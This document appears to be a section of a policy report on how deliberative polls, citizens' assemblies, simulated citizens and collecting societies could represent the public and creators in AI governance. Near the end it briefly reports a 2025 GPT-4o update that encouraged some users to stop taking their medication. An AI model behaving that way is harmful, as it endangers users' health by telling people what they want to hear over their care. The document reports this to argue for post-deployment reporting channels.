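### Who turns up

Chang and colleagues describe Meta's participants as highly representative and say the results apply to each country's general population, but the recruitment figures are a reason for more caution. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels, which people join voluntarily. About a third, 5,476, were interested in taking part. Stanford invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 completed the process.

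The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members also came from the interested third. Comparing the two groups shows whether participants differ from other volunteers, but gives no information about the two-thirds who said no. As with the Dutch pension survey, what most volunteers prefer may not be what most people prefer. Weighting the answers by age, gender and education wouldn't help if interested and uninterested people of the same age, gender and education disagreed. Stanford could easily check for such disagreement if the first survey included the proposals, since the uninterested people answered it too.

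The volunteers who took part sometimes differed from those who did not. Before anyone had deliberated, German participants' ratings differed significantly from those of the German control group on 13 of the 36 proposals for which the researchers published a comparison. Chance alone would produce about two such differences. For example, the German participants were less willing than the control group to let informed users do whatever they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships. The groups differed on only three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. The German result is a reason for caution about the final ratings, because they carry over any differences that participants brought with them.

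EPFL started from a better list than a commercial panel. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, but only 734 people answered the survey, and 177 of them were available for all four days. These 177 were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers partly corrected this in the final draw but overshot on education, as 37.5 percent of the assembly had a degree, compared with 44 percent of respondents. They couldn't correct for the 90 percent who never replied, some of whom, according to EPFL, may have felt they didn't know enough about AI.

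Forty people is also a small sample. If 60 percent of the population holds a view, a perfectly random group of 40 has about a 7 percent chance of containing a majority against it. At 55 percent, the chance is about 21 percent. An assembly is therefore better at finding proposals and reasons than at measuring how many people agree with them. The same caution applies to Stanford's October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which regulates automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The poll had 202 participants from across the country but only 52 from Colorado (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

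### What deliberation changes

Participants in a deliberative poll are supposed to end up with different views from the people they represent. Otherwise, an ordinary survey would give the same results for less money. But if their views change a lot, the participants no longer think like the public, most of whom haven't heard the arguments that persuaded them.

Meta's forum changed participants' opinions on only a minority of proposals. After allowing for changes in the control group, American participants moved significantly on 4 of the 36 proposals, Brazilians on 7, Germans on 8 and Spaniards on 11. That is 30 significant shifts in 144 comparisons, where about seven would be expected by chance. The largest shift was in Brazil, where participants turned against chatbots using past conversations without the user's knowledge. Their rating fell by about 1.1 points more than the control group's,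 from a starting point of 5.1. Americans moved the same way by 0.6 points.

For most of the proposals, then, a good survey would have given Meta roughly the same answer. Deliberation made a difference on the privacy question. That difference is easy to defend, and isn't a distortion of people's views, because they plausibly became more careful once they had considered what their old conversations contained.

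In all four countries, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose over the weekend, for example from 50 to 54 percent in the United States and from 66 to 75 percent in Spain. The Swiss participants' views of AI became more favourable too. These changes are harder to interpret. People may become less worried about AI as they learn more about it, or they may be responding to the organisers, who develop AI in one case and research it in the other. Many of Meta's participants had also tried a chatbot for the first time, which could have changed their minds without any deliberation.

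An organiser could separate these explanations by giving half the groups a briefing written by AI companies and the other half one written by the companies' critics, with each side choosing its own experts. If both halves reached similar conclusions, those conclusions would probably reflect the participants' own views. If they didn't, the difference would directly measure the briefing's influence.

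### Did the sponsor have to listen?

OpenAI acted on some of the results but, as the sponsor, decided which changes to make. Its researchers turned disagreements with the Spec into proposed changes, partly by having a reasoning model search for rules that would bring the Spec closer to participants' rankings. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They weighed risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would recognise the proposals as their own.

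The 80 percent agreement also doesn't show how closely the Spec follows public opinion. Agreement would be 80 percent if people split 80 to 20 on every comparison and the Spec always sided with the majority, and then no single set of rules could do better. It would also be 80 percent if people were unanimous and the Spec contradicted them a fifth of the time. OpenAI has released the data, so researchers could check which case is closer to the truth. The model that did the ranking was also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the Spec.

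Ovadya and colleagues propose "Democracy Levels", milestones that describe how much power a sponsor has given away. They modelled the levels on the ones engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Role of the public process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the sponsor decides alone | A company writes its own rules |
| 1 | Informs the sponsor | Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Meta's Community Forums |
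| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the sponsor vetoes or amends it by rules set beforehand | None of the exercises here |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The Dutch pension fund's vote on sustainable investment |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | None of the exercises here |

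The Dutch fund is not one of their examples, but it fits because its board promised beforehand to carry out the result. Meta's Community Forums are supposed to represent the public, but Meta can ignore them. The company does have to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether it was right to remove or keep posts, though that board was not designed for public representation.

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, emphasises this gap. Its *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech by the organisation's head, Claudia Chwalisz, who argued that the labs set the agenda, keep the results advisory and sometimes use narrow samples or filter out people who don't know about AI. She asked whether such exercises could ever amount to real oversight, or whether they were "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

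Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, don't dispute that the exercises are only advisory, but they argue that companies, organisers and the public need practice, and that binding a company to a badly made decision can be worse than not binding it. They also think companies can act faster than regulators and know more about their own systems. Chwalisz likewise called the experiments useful building blocks, so the disagreement is about whether advisory exercises lead to binding ones.

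The record so far supports the critics. Meta held its first forum in 2022, and the one in 2025 was still at level 1. More companies have joined, but Stanford and Meta report no commitment by any of them to adopt the results. A Meta official told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real" while the company worked out how best to use such input. Reaching level 2 wouldn't take much. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Anthropic would have come close if it had set rules in advance for merging, rewording and rejecting the public's principles. OpenAI could do the same by adopting changes that most participants want unless a published safety rule forbids them.

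Other critics doubt that random selection is the right basis for representing the public. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that supporters of citizens' panels imagine disinterested individuals reasoning together, when politics mostly consists of organised groups with conflicting interests. People form their views within families, unions, churches and parties, and accept compromises because they expect to meet the same opponents again. In their view, a panel that dissolves after a weekend has no power to press its demands.

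Their main example is the American algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate but later had to make room for patients and donors' families. It took a decade to reach a result most of them could accept. Hollywood's unions also fit the argument. The Writers Guild's members could strike, and the studios agreed to notify the guild of AI licences. Meta has agreed to nothing comparable with its 1,545 participants.

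But organised groups represent the public badly in a different way. The patients who attended ten years of meetings about kidneys weren't a random sample of patients, and in collecting societies a well-organised minority can write the rules for everyone else. A panel is more useful as a check on such groups. If a union and a company agreed on rules for synthetic performers, for example, a panel could reveal whether audiences, who took no part in the negotiations, objected to them.

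Some recent proposals would make panels permanent or independent of the companies. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent one in Britain. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly to help set the speed of AI development. They argue that AI companies and governments would accept a slowdown if they trusted their rivals to do the same, and that an assembly independent of all of them could be a witness they all trust. Independence would remove the sponsor's control of the agenda, but it would not by itself oblige any government to act. Recruiting a fair sample of humanity would also be much harder than recruiting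 one of French-speaking Switzerland.

### Predicting people instead of asking them

A weekend panel of 1,500 people takes months to organise, so researchers have looked for ways to use AI models for some of the work. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, sort these projects by the job the model does. A model can summarise what people wrote, draft statements that a group might accept, moderate a discussion, or stand in for a person by predicting their choices.

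Using AI to draft group statements has the best evidence behind it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system that reads participants' written opinions, drafts a group statement and revises it after they criticise it. Participants endorsed its statements more strongly than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when participants only shared their opinions with one another. Participants still judge the statement themselves, so a bad draft does limited harm. But a statement can win wide support by leaving out whatever people disagree about, and a company could then cite a consensus that leaves those disagreements unresolved.

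Another project, *Generative Social Choice*, uses a model to write a short list of statements instead of a single one for everyone, with a rule that protects minorities. If a list for 100 people has room for five statements, the rule forbids ignoring any 20 people who strongly share a view. According to Lazar and Manuali, 84 percent of participants in a test on abortion policy said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This works well for describing opinion, but a law or a chatbot's default behaviour is a single decision, so somebody still has to choose among the five statements.

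Other projects have the model vote or argue in a person's place. One team trained models on survey answers from Brazil's 2022 election to predict people's views on policies, with the idea that the models could later represent them in a collective decision. Another trained models to represent a person within a group. Unlike a panel, this would include everyone, and nobody would have to attend.

The most detailed test of how accurately AI models simulate citizens is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as each person would. It matched people's actual answers about 69 percent of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81 percent of the time, so the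 model was about 85 percent as accurate as they were. Today's models are much stronger and may do better. But a two-hour interview takes longer than most people would spend on voting, and a model that knows only someone's age, income and party has much less information.

### Whom the models get wrong

Models that know little about a person tend to fall back on stereotypes. Park and colleagues found that accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups when models received interviews than when they received only a demographic description. An earlier study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), found that models at the time expressed opinions far from those of many American groups, including people over 65, even when told to answer as members of those groups.

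Average accuracy can hide this problem. Imagine a vote among 1,000 citizens, 800 from a large group and 200 from a small one. If 45 percent of the large group and 80 percent of the small group support a proposal, it passes with 520 votes.

| Model's errors | People it gets wrong | Predicted yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 520 | Passes |
| 15% of everyone, at random | 150 | About 514 | Usually passes |
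| 15% of the small group's supporters, whom it takes for opponents | 24 | 496 | Fails |

A model that is wrong about 24 people can reverse the result if its errors all go the same way. One that is wrong about 150 people usually doesn't, because its errors mostly cancel out. Anyone using such a model would therefore have to publish its accuracy for each group and the direction of its mistakes. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because the model in the last row of the table can reverse the result even though it is 97.6 percent accurate.

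Models trained on ordinary surveys also predict what people would say today, before being briefed. They would therefore carry the public's existing misunderstandings into the decision, whereas a panel tries to correct them. AI tools in other fields, such as those fund managers use to vote shares, apply a written policy that outsiders could in principle compare with the votes. Simulations of citizens can't be checked this way, because nobody has written down what most citizens want.

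### Should models vote at all?

Lazar and Manuali's objection would apply even if the predictions were perfect. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and lose that value when automated. They also argue that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need a fair and transparent procedure for settling their disagreements. They conclude that models should be "kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes", though they think models could help in informal public debate, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account.

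A perfect prediction of what an informed person would choose would be perfectly faithful by the delegate standard, so the first argument concerns something that standard doesn't measure. The second argument matters under any standard, because a losing side can recount ballots but can't easily check whether a model understood its supporters. To check for the kind of error in the table's last row, it would have to ask those people how they would have voted, which would leave little reason to use the model.

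The objection is weaker where nobody would otherwise be asked. Only 393 Americans took part in Meta's 2023 forum, and the company makes many decisions about its chatbots without a forum. For those decisions, predicting what users want may be better than relying on a product manager's guess. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook, describes several chapters that also favour using AI to support human deliberation or help people delegate their votes.

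The danger is that a company that can simulate the public cheaply has less reason to assemble real people. The Swiss participants watched the organisers edit the proposals on a large screen and could object to a word they disliked, whereas a simulated citizen can't object or tell a journalist that the company misused the results.

Stanford already has much of what researchers would need for a fair test of AI models that simulate citizens. They could train a model on how the forums' participants changed their minds, and have it predict how each member of a control group would answer after deliberating. They could then invite a random half of that group to deliberate and compare their answers with the predictions, separately by age, education and politics. The 2023 and 2024 control groups alone had more than 2,100 members.

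## How should a body that speaks for creators or the public on AI be built and checked?

No body has represented people on AI for long enough to show which designs work. Designers of such a body have to rely on evidence from share voting and royalties, only some of which applies to AI.

### What carries over from shares and royalties

Investors in a fund mostly share the aim of a good return, though they have other wishes too. *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) cites a survey in which people wanted companies to boycott Russia after the invasion of Ukraine despite the cost. An investor who loses a vote on such a question still gets the return, but a novelist who refuses AI training on principle may get nothing they value from a licence, however high the fee.

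The earlier formula for delegating fails for such people because it treats every wish as a price. Suppose four novelists want £90, £95, £100 and £105, and a fifth names £10,000 to make a point. The average is £2,078, which suits nobody. The median, or middle answer, is a sensible £100, but it would commit the fifth novelist to a licence they reject. A body can therefore reasonably set the price for authors who want to license, but each author should decide whether to license.

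Mistakes in share voting are also easier to correct than mistakes in licensing books for AI training. Shareholders can file a failed proposal again the next year, as Microsoft's have, whereas a model keeps what it learned from a book. Proxy advisors gradually adjust their advice when clients disagree, but if a collecting society did the same, the change would come too late for books a developer had already used. A society therefore needs to ask its members before it signs a training licence, but it can license a look-up service first and check with them afterwards if the service can drop a book the next day.

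Finally, a fund can split its votes and a society can leave out the authors who refuse, but most rules for a model's behaviour apply to everyone. A company can let users adjust a chatbot's tone, but it can't sensibly let each user decide whether the chatbot helps people make weapons.

| Finding from funds and societies | Training licences | Rules for a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Most people keep the default | Holds | Most people have no default to change |
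| People who answer differ from people who don't | Holds | Holds |
| Whoever writes the options has a lot of influence | Holds | Holds, probably more strongly |
| Letting people choose separately reduces mismatches | Holds, if refusers can stay out | Mostly fails |
| An informed body can beat individuals | Holds for price, not for whether to license | Plausible on technical questions, but unmeasured |
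| A body can correct a mistake next year | Fails | Holds for most rules, which a company can rewrite |

### A licence offered to 100,000 authors

A society of 100,000 authors might email its members about a developer's offer to license their books for AI training. If 5 percent answer and 60 percent of those are in favour, 3,000 have said yes, 2,000 have said no and 95,000 have not replied. The licence would cover 3,000 authors under opt-in and 98,000 under opt-out. In both cases the society could announce that 60 percent of respondents supported it.

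If the 5,000 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points. But they chose to answer, so the margin says little about the real error. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out an exact formula for that error, from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction who answer, *σ* is the spread of opinion (0.5 when people split evenly between yes and no), and *ρ* is the correlation between answering and being in favour. With *f* at 0.05, the middle term is 4.36. If true support is 50 percent, and 6 percent of supporters answer but 4 percent of opponents do, the correlation is only 0.046 but the error is 10 points. The 5,000 answers are then about as accurate as a random sample of 25 authors, which would typically also be off by 10 points.

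More answers wouldn't necessarily help. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a poll on the 2024 American presidential election, shows that when the response rate and the correlation stay the same, a larger sample is more likely to be wrong by more than its stated margin of error. A society of a million authors would still be off by 10 points, but its apparent margin of error would shrink to 0.4 points.

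Even very large surveys can be far off. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined a survey run through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, its estimate of US vaccination was 70 percent, while the official figure was 53 percent, according to Harvard (2021).

The society's 5,000 answers are compatible with very different memberships:

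| True support | Who answers more readily | Willing authors left out under opt-in | Unwilling authors included under opt-out | Likely result of a random sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Supporters, 2.25 times | 37,000 | 58,000 | 37–43% |
| 50% | Supporters, 1.5 times | 47,000 | 48,000 | 47–53% |
| 60% | Neither | 57,000 | 38,000 | 57–63% |
| 70% | Opponents, about 1.6 times | 67,000 | 28,000 | 67–73% |

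A random sample of 1,000 could tell these cases apart if most of the 1,000 reply. If true support is 50 percent, and reminders bring in 75 percent of the sampled supporters and 65 percent of the opponents, the society gets 700 answers, 53.6 percent of them in favour. The bias is 3.6 points, about the same as the margin of error and much smaller than 10 points. Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* reports that a smaller Ipsos survey got vaccination rates about right, but warns that even random samples can be badly biased by who is willing to respond.

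The sample shows how many authors each default would wrongly include or leave out, but it doesn't settle who should be in the licence. At 60 percent support, opt-out is better only if wrongly including an author is less than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly leaving one out. At 70 percent the limit is 2.4. Since training is hard to undo, opt-in looks right in every row. But 3,000 authors are probably too few to interest a developer, since the deal in the earlier example with fixed costs of £300,000 needed more than 30,000 novels. The society's main problem is that 95,000 authors didn't respond.

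### Defaults, options and a separate mandate

The society could get more answers by asking when authors already have a reason to respond. For example, it could put the question on the page where they confirm their bank details for royalties, with no answer preselected. If 80,000 answered and half said yes, the licence would cover the 40,000 who chose it. Some authors would click without thinking in order to get paid, so the society should email authors their answers and wait a few weeks before signing. It would need to send a letter to authors who earn no royalties.

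Most authors would need only a short list of options, such as no AI use, look-up only, or look-up and training. Each label should describe what will happen to the book, because Vanguard's savers chose a voting policy by its name and got votes on auditors that they didn't expect. The society could ask 200 authors how each option would treat five cases, then rewrite any label that many of them misread.

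Three options still can't accommodate an author who would allow training for medical research but not for a system that writes novels. Brav and colleagues point to algorithms that work out a person's views in a few questions by choosing each question based on the previous answers. These algorithms would capture more of what authors want, but could divide the catalogue into pieces too small to sell.

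Any of these choices requires AI to be a separate item in the society's mandate, as it is at BECS. The mandate should probably also expire after three years or so, because someone who agrees to today's uses may object to later ones. But many satisfied authors will forget to renew, so the catalogue will shrink each time.

### Who votes, and on what

Collecting societies have struggled to choose between equal votes and votes weighted by income. Hart and colleagues suggest a compromise for index funds. An assembly of 150 investors, drawn by lot each year, would write guidelines on how the fund votes on environmental, social and political issues. Investors would get lottery tickets in proportion to their money, but nobody could be drawn twice, and each member would have one vote.

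In the earlier example, the 50 high earners who received 68 percent of the society's income would hold 68 percent of the tickets. Nearly all 50 would be drawn, but they would fill only about a third of the 150 seats. As with votes, equal shares of tickets seem better for deciding whether to allow AI training at all.

The assembly would meet for two weekends. At the first, members would choose their topics, and a committee of ten would then decide which information and experts the assembly needed. At the second, members would write the guidelines. They would therefore control the agenda, unlike participants in Meta's forums. Initially, the fund could overrule the guidelines, but only if it gave detailed reasons.

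Hart and colleagues estimate that meeting in person would cost about $4,400 per member, or $660,000 for a body of 150. If the body met online, paying its members would cost $120,000. For a society of 100,000 authors, that is $6.60 per author in person or $1.20 online, before paying organisers and experts.

A small assembly can easily get a close question wrong. With 100 members and a simple majority, a position that 49 percent of investors hold would win 38 percent of the time. Hart and colleagues would therefore require 60 percent of the votes, which cuts the risk to about 1 percent. But they deliberately ignore the opposite mistake, which is rejecting a proposal that most investors support. Under the 60 percent rule, an assembly of 150 would reject a proposal with 55 percent support among investors about nine times in ten.

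That bias is reasonable for a training licence, where wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly agreeing. It is much harder to defend on questions such as whether a chatbot may use old conversations without telling the user, because there a high threshold protects whatever the company already does.

Brav and colleagues doubt that assembly members would work hard, and worry that someone could bribe them. They add that investors' values differ so much that a small group's choice may not match what investors want overall. A society could partly address these concerns by letting the assembly draft the terms of a licence but having every member vote on the largest question, whether to license training at all. A direct vote costs little online, but if turnout is low it has the same bias as the email to 100,000 authors.

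The body should also publish the losing side's views. *Generative Social Choice* uses a rule that protects minorities. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies a similar rule to online comments, and *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stronger version. If a report has room for ten statements and a fifth of participants agree on two statements, about two of the ten should be statements they support.

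Openness weakens the society's position in negotiations, though. If a developer learns that half the authors would accept £50, it won't offer £100. The society can publish how many authors are for and against, with reasons, and keep the prices they would accept confidential until it has signed.

### Pay and exit

Paying a society's managers according to members' satisfaction would give them a reason to find out what members want. Paying proxy advisors by the uptake of their policies is a similar idea. Brav and colleagues warn that advisors might then pay brokers to promote a policy, and that fund managers might undercut the advisors with cheap policies of their own. Savers also rarely switch, so an advisor would need to attract them only once.

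Satisfaction measured in a random sample of members is harder to manipulate, but it is noisy. With 1,000 members surveyed a year, a change of less than about four points could be chance, so bonuses for small improvements would mostly reward luck. Members may also be satisfied because royalties rose for reasons unrelated to the managers. A bonus based on how often the society's decisions matched the sample's answers would reward faithful representation more directly, although managers could improve their score by avoiding difficult decisions.

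People who disagree also need a way to leave. Hart and colleagues would let investors leave the assembly's system before the assembly meets and, at least initially, after it has decided. Their example is a Catholic investor who ignores the assembly until it supports a proposal on access to abortion. The risk is that large investors will lobby the assembly and withdraw their votes if they lose.

The best time for authors to leave is after the society has agreed the licence terms and before it signs. Ninety days would be long enough to write to everyone twice. At BECS, performers had 30 days to leave, starting from the vote on the mandate, when they couldn't yet know what any licence would say. A developer may dislike negotiating for a catalogue that could shrink before the deal is signed, but the contract could let it withdraw if too many authors leave.

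### A yearly sample

The most direct check on an existing body is to measure its avoidable distortion every year by briefing and questioning a new random sample of its members. For a training licence, the auditor has to question the sample beforehand, for the reasons above.

A sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate the views of the whole membership but not those of its smaller groups. If translators are 2 percent of members, the sample will contain about 20 of them, and the margin of error on their views will be about 22 points. Sampling another 180 translators reduces that margin to about 7 points. The auditor then has to weight translators' answers back to their 2 percent share when reporting the overall result.

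Someone outside the body should choose the questions, draw the sample and write the briefing. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) draw on financial auditing to suggest that firms auditing AI companies shouldn't sell them other services and should rotate periodically. The same rules would suit an auditor of a collecting society, and they address the kind of conflict ISS has when it sells consulting to companies whose ballots it judges.

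### Conditions from social choice theory

A yearly sample tests particular decisions, and social choice theorists also ask whether the procedure behind them has properties that any sensible procedure should have. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI systems. It treats a system as a function that takes a request and the stated preferences of several groups and returns an outcome. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses, and education authorities, parents and universities each say what it should include. The company that controls the system is not one of the groups.

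Their **participation** condition requires that nobody ends up with a worse outcome, by their own preferences, because they took part. Ordinary rules can break it. Suppose a society's vote counts only if at least 5,000 members take part. If 3,000 vote for a licence and 1,999 against, the vote fails because turnout is one short. If one more opponent votes, turnout reaches 5,000 and the licence passes, so that opponent would have done better by not voting. The society can fix this by requiring a minimum number of yes votes instead of a minimum turnout.

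**Pareto efficiency** rules out an outcome if another available one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. For example, two offers might pay the same fee, but only one requires the developer to name authors whose books it draws on. If some authors prefer the offer with names and none prefer the one without, signing the one without is inefficient. An auditor could check for this by showing the sample both the signed contract and the offers the society turned down. But an efficient outcome can still be unfair, since, as Bachmann and colleagues note, it can be ideal for one group and terrible for everyone else.

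Few real systems will meet these conditions every time, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations. For participation, a tester would run many requests with and without a group's preferences and record how often the group does worse when its preferences are included. For efficiency, the tester would compare the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores everybody's input. If everyone prefers the answer that ignores their input, the consultation did harm. OpenAI could run a version of this test by asking a new sample of people to choose between unlabelled answers from before and after it changed the Model Spec.

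A body that completely ignored its members would pass the participation test, because taking part would never change anything. It would also satisfy anonymity, another standard condition, because it would treat all members equally. The tests are therefore useful only when used together and alongside the yearly sample.

Bachmann and colleagues also want fairness over time, meaning that a group with a given share of the people should influence at least that share of the decisions. Suppose the same 70 percent of members disagree with the other 30 percent on each of ten rules for a chatbot. Under majority rule, the 70 percent decide all ten, and 30 percent of individual preferences go unmet. Letting the minority decide three rules raises the unmet share to 42 percent. This is worth doing only if the minority cares more than about 2.3 times as much about those three rules as the majority does,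 which could easily be true of a religious minority and rules on religious content.

They would apply collective decisions much earlier than companies now do, starting with whether to build a system for a given use at all. People could agree on minimum standards beforehand, such as a maximum level of bias in software that filters job applications, and the developer could release the system only if it met them. None of the company consultations so far has let the public make that kind of decision.

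### The right to object

Members of a sample can only answer the questions they are asked. Cohen and Suzor argue that public consultations on AI also need contestation, meaning that outside groups can challenge decisions and expect a response. They say this requires the ability to organise, a division of power, and independent information.

Members of a collecting society find it hard to organise because only the society has everyone's address. The society could forward a message from any group that collects, for instance, 200 signatures to all members. Cohen and Suzor suggest that members of bodies such as standards committees should be able to publish dissenting opinions and compete for the chair.

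OpenAI's experience shows that dividing power on paper isn't enough. In 2023 its non-profit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave clear reasons, which made the decision look arbitrary. They favour several partly independent checks over one body with a veto, and they want the people in these roles protected from dismissal. They would also let people whose data an intermediary has licensed sue over a breach of the contract if the intermediary won't. An author could then sue a developer that broke its licence even if the author's collecting society didn't want to upset a customer.

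They propose something like freedom-of-information requests to companies, with limited grounds for refusal. A society could accept the same duty and publish its AI contracts with only the prices removed.

The main objection is that contestation favours well-organised minorities, and Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that companies listen more to groups that bring in revenue. A society could reduce the problem by putting a question to a random sample of members when it receives a petition, and waiting for the result before signing a deal. An organised minority could then raise a question without controlling the answer. The society might lose a deal by waiting, so a petition should need enough signatures to deter people who only want to delay.

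Some problems appear only after a system is in use. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, encouraged some users to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week of complaints online. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that social media catches only the failures that make popular posts. They propose a permanent channel where people report bad experiences with a particular system, and an administrator adds up the reports and acts on patterns. They base the proposal on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, which looks for and investigates problems that people report more often than expected.

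Authors could use such a channel to report that a licensed model had reproduced their text or that a payment hadn't arrived. It would work best if neither the society nor the developer ran it. Because people choose whether to send reports, as the 5,000 chose to answer the email, fifty reports about one licence would be a good reason to audit its payments but wouldn't show how many authors had been underpaid.
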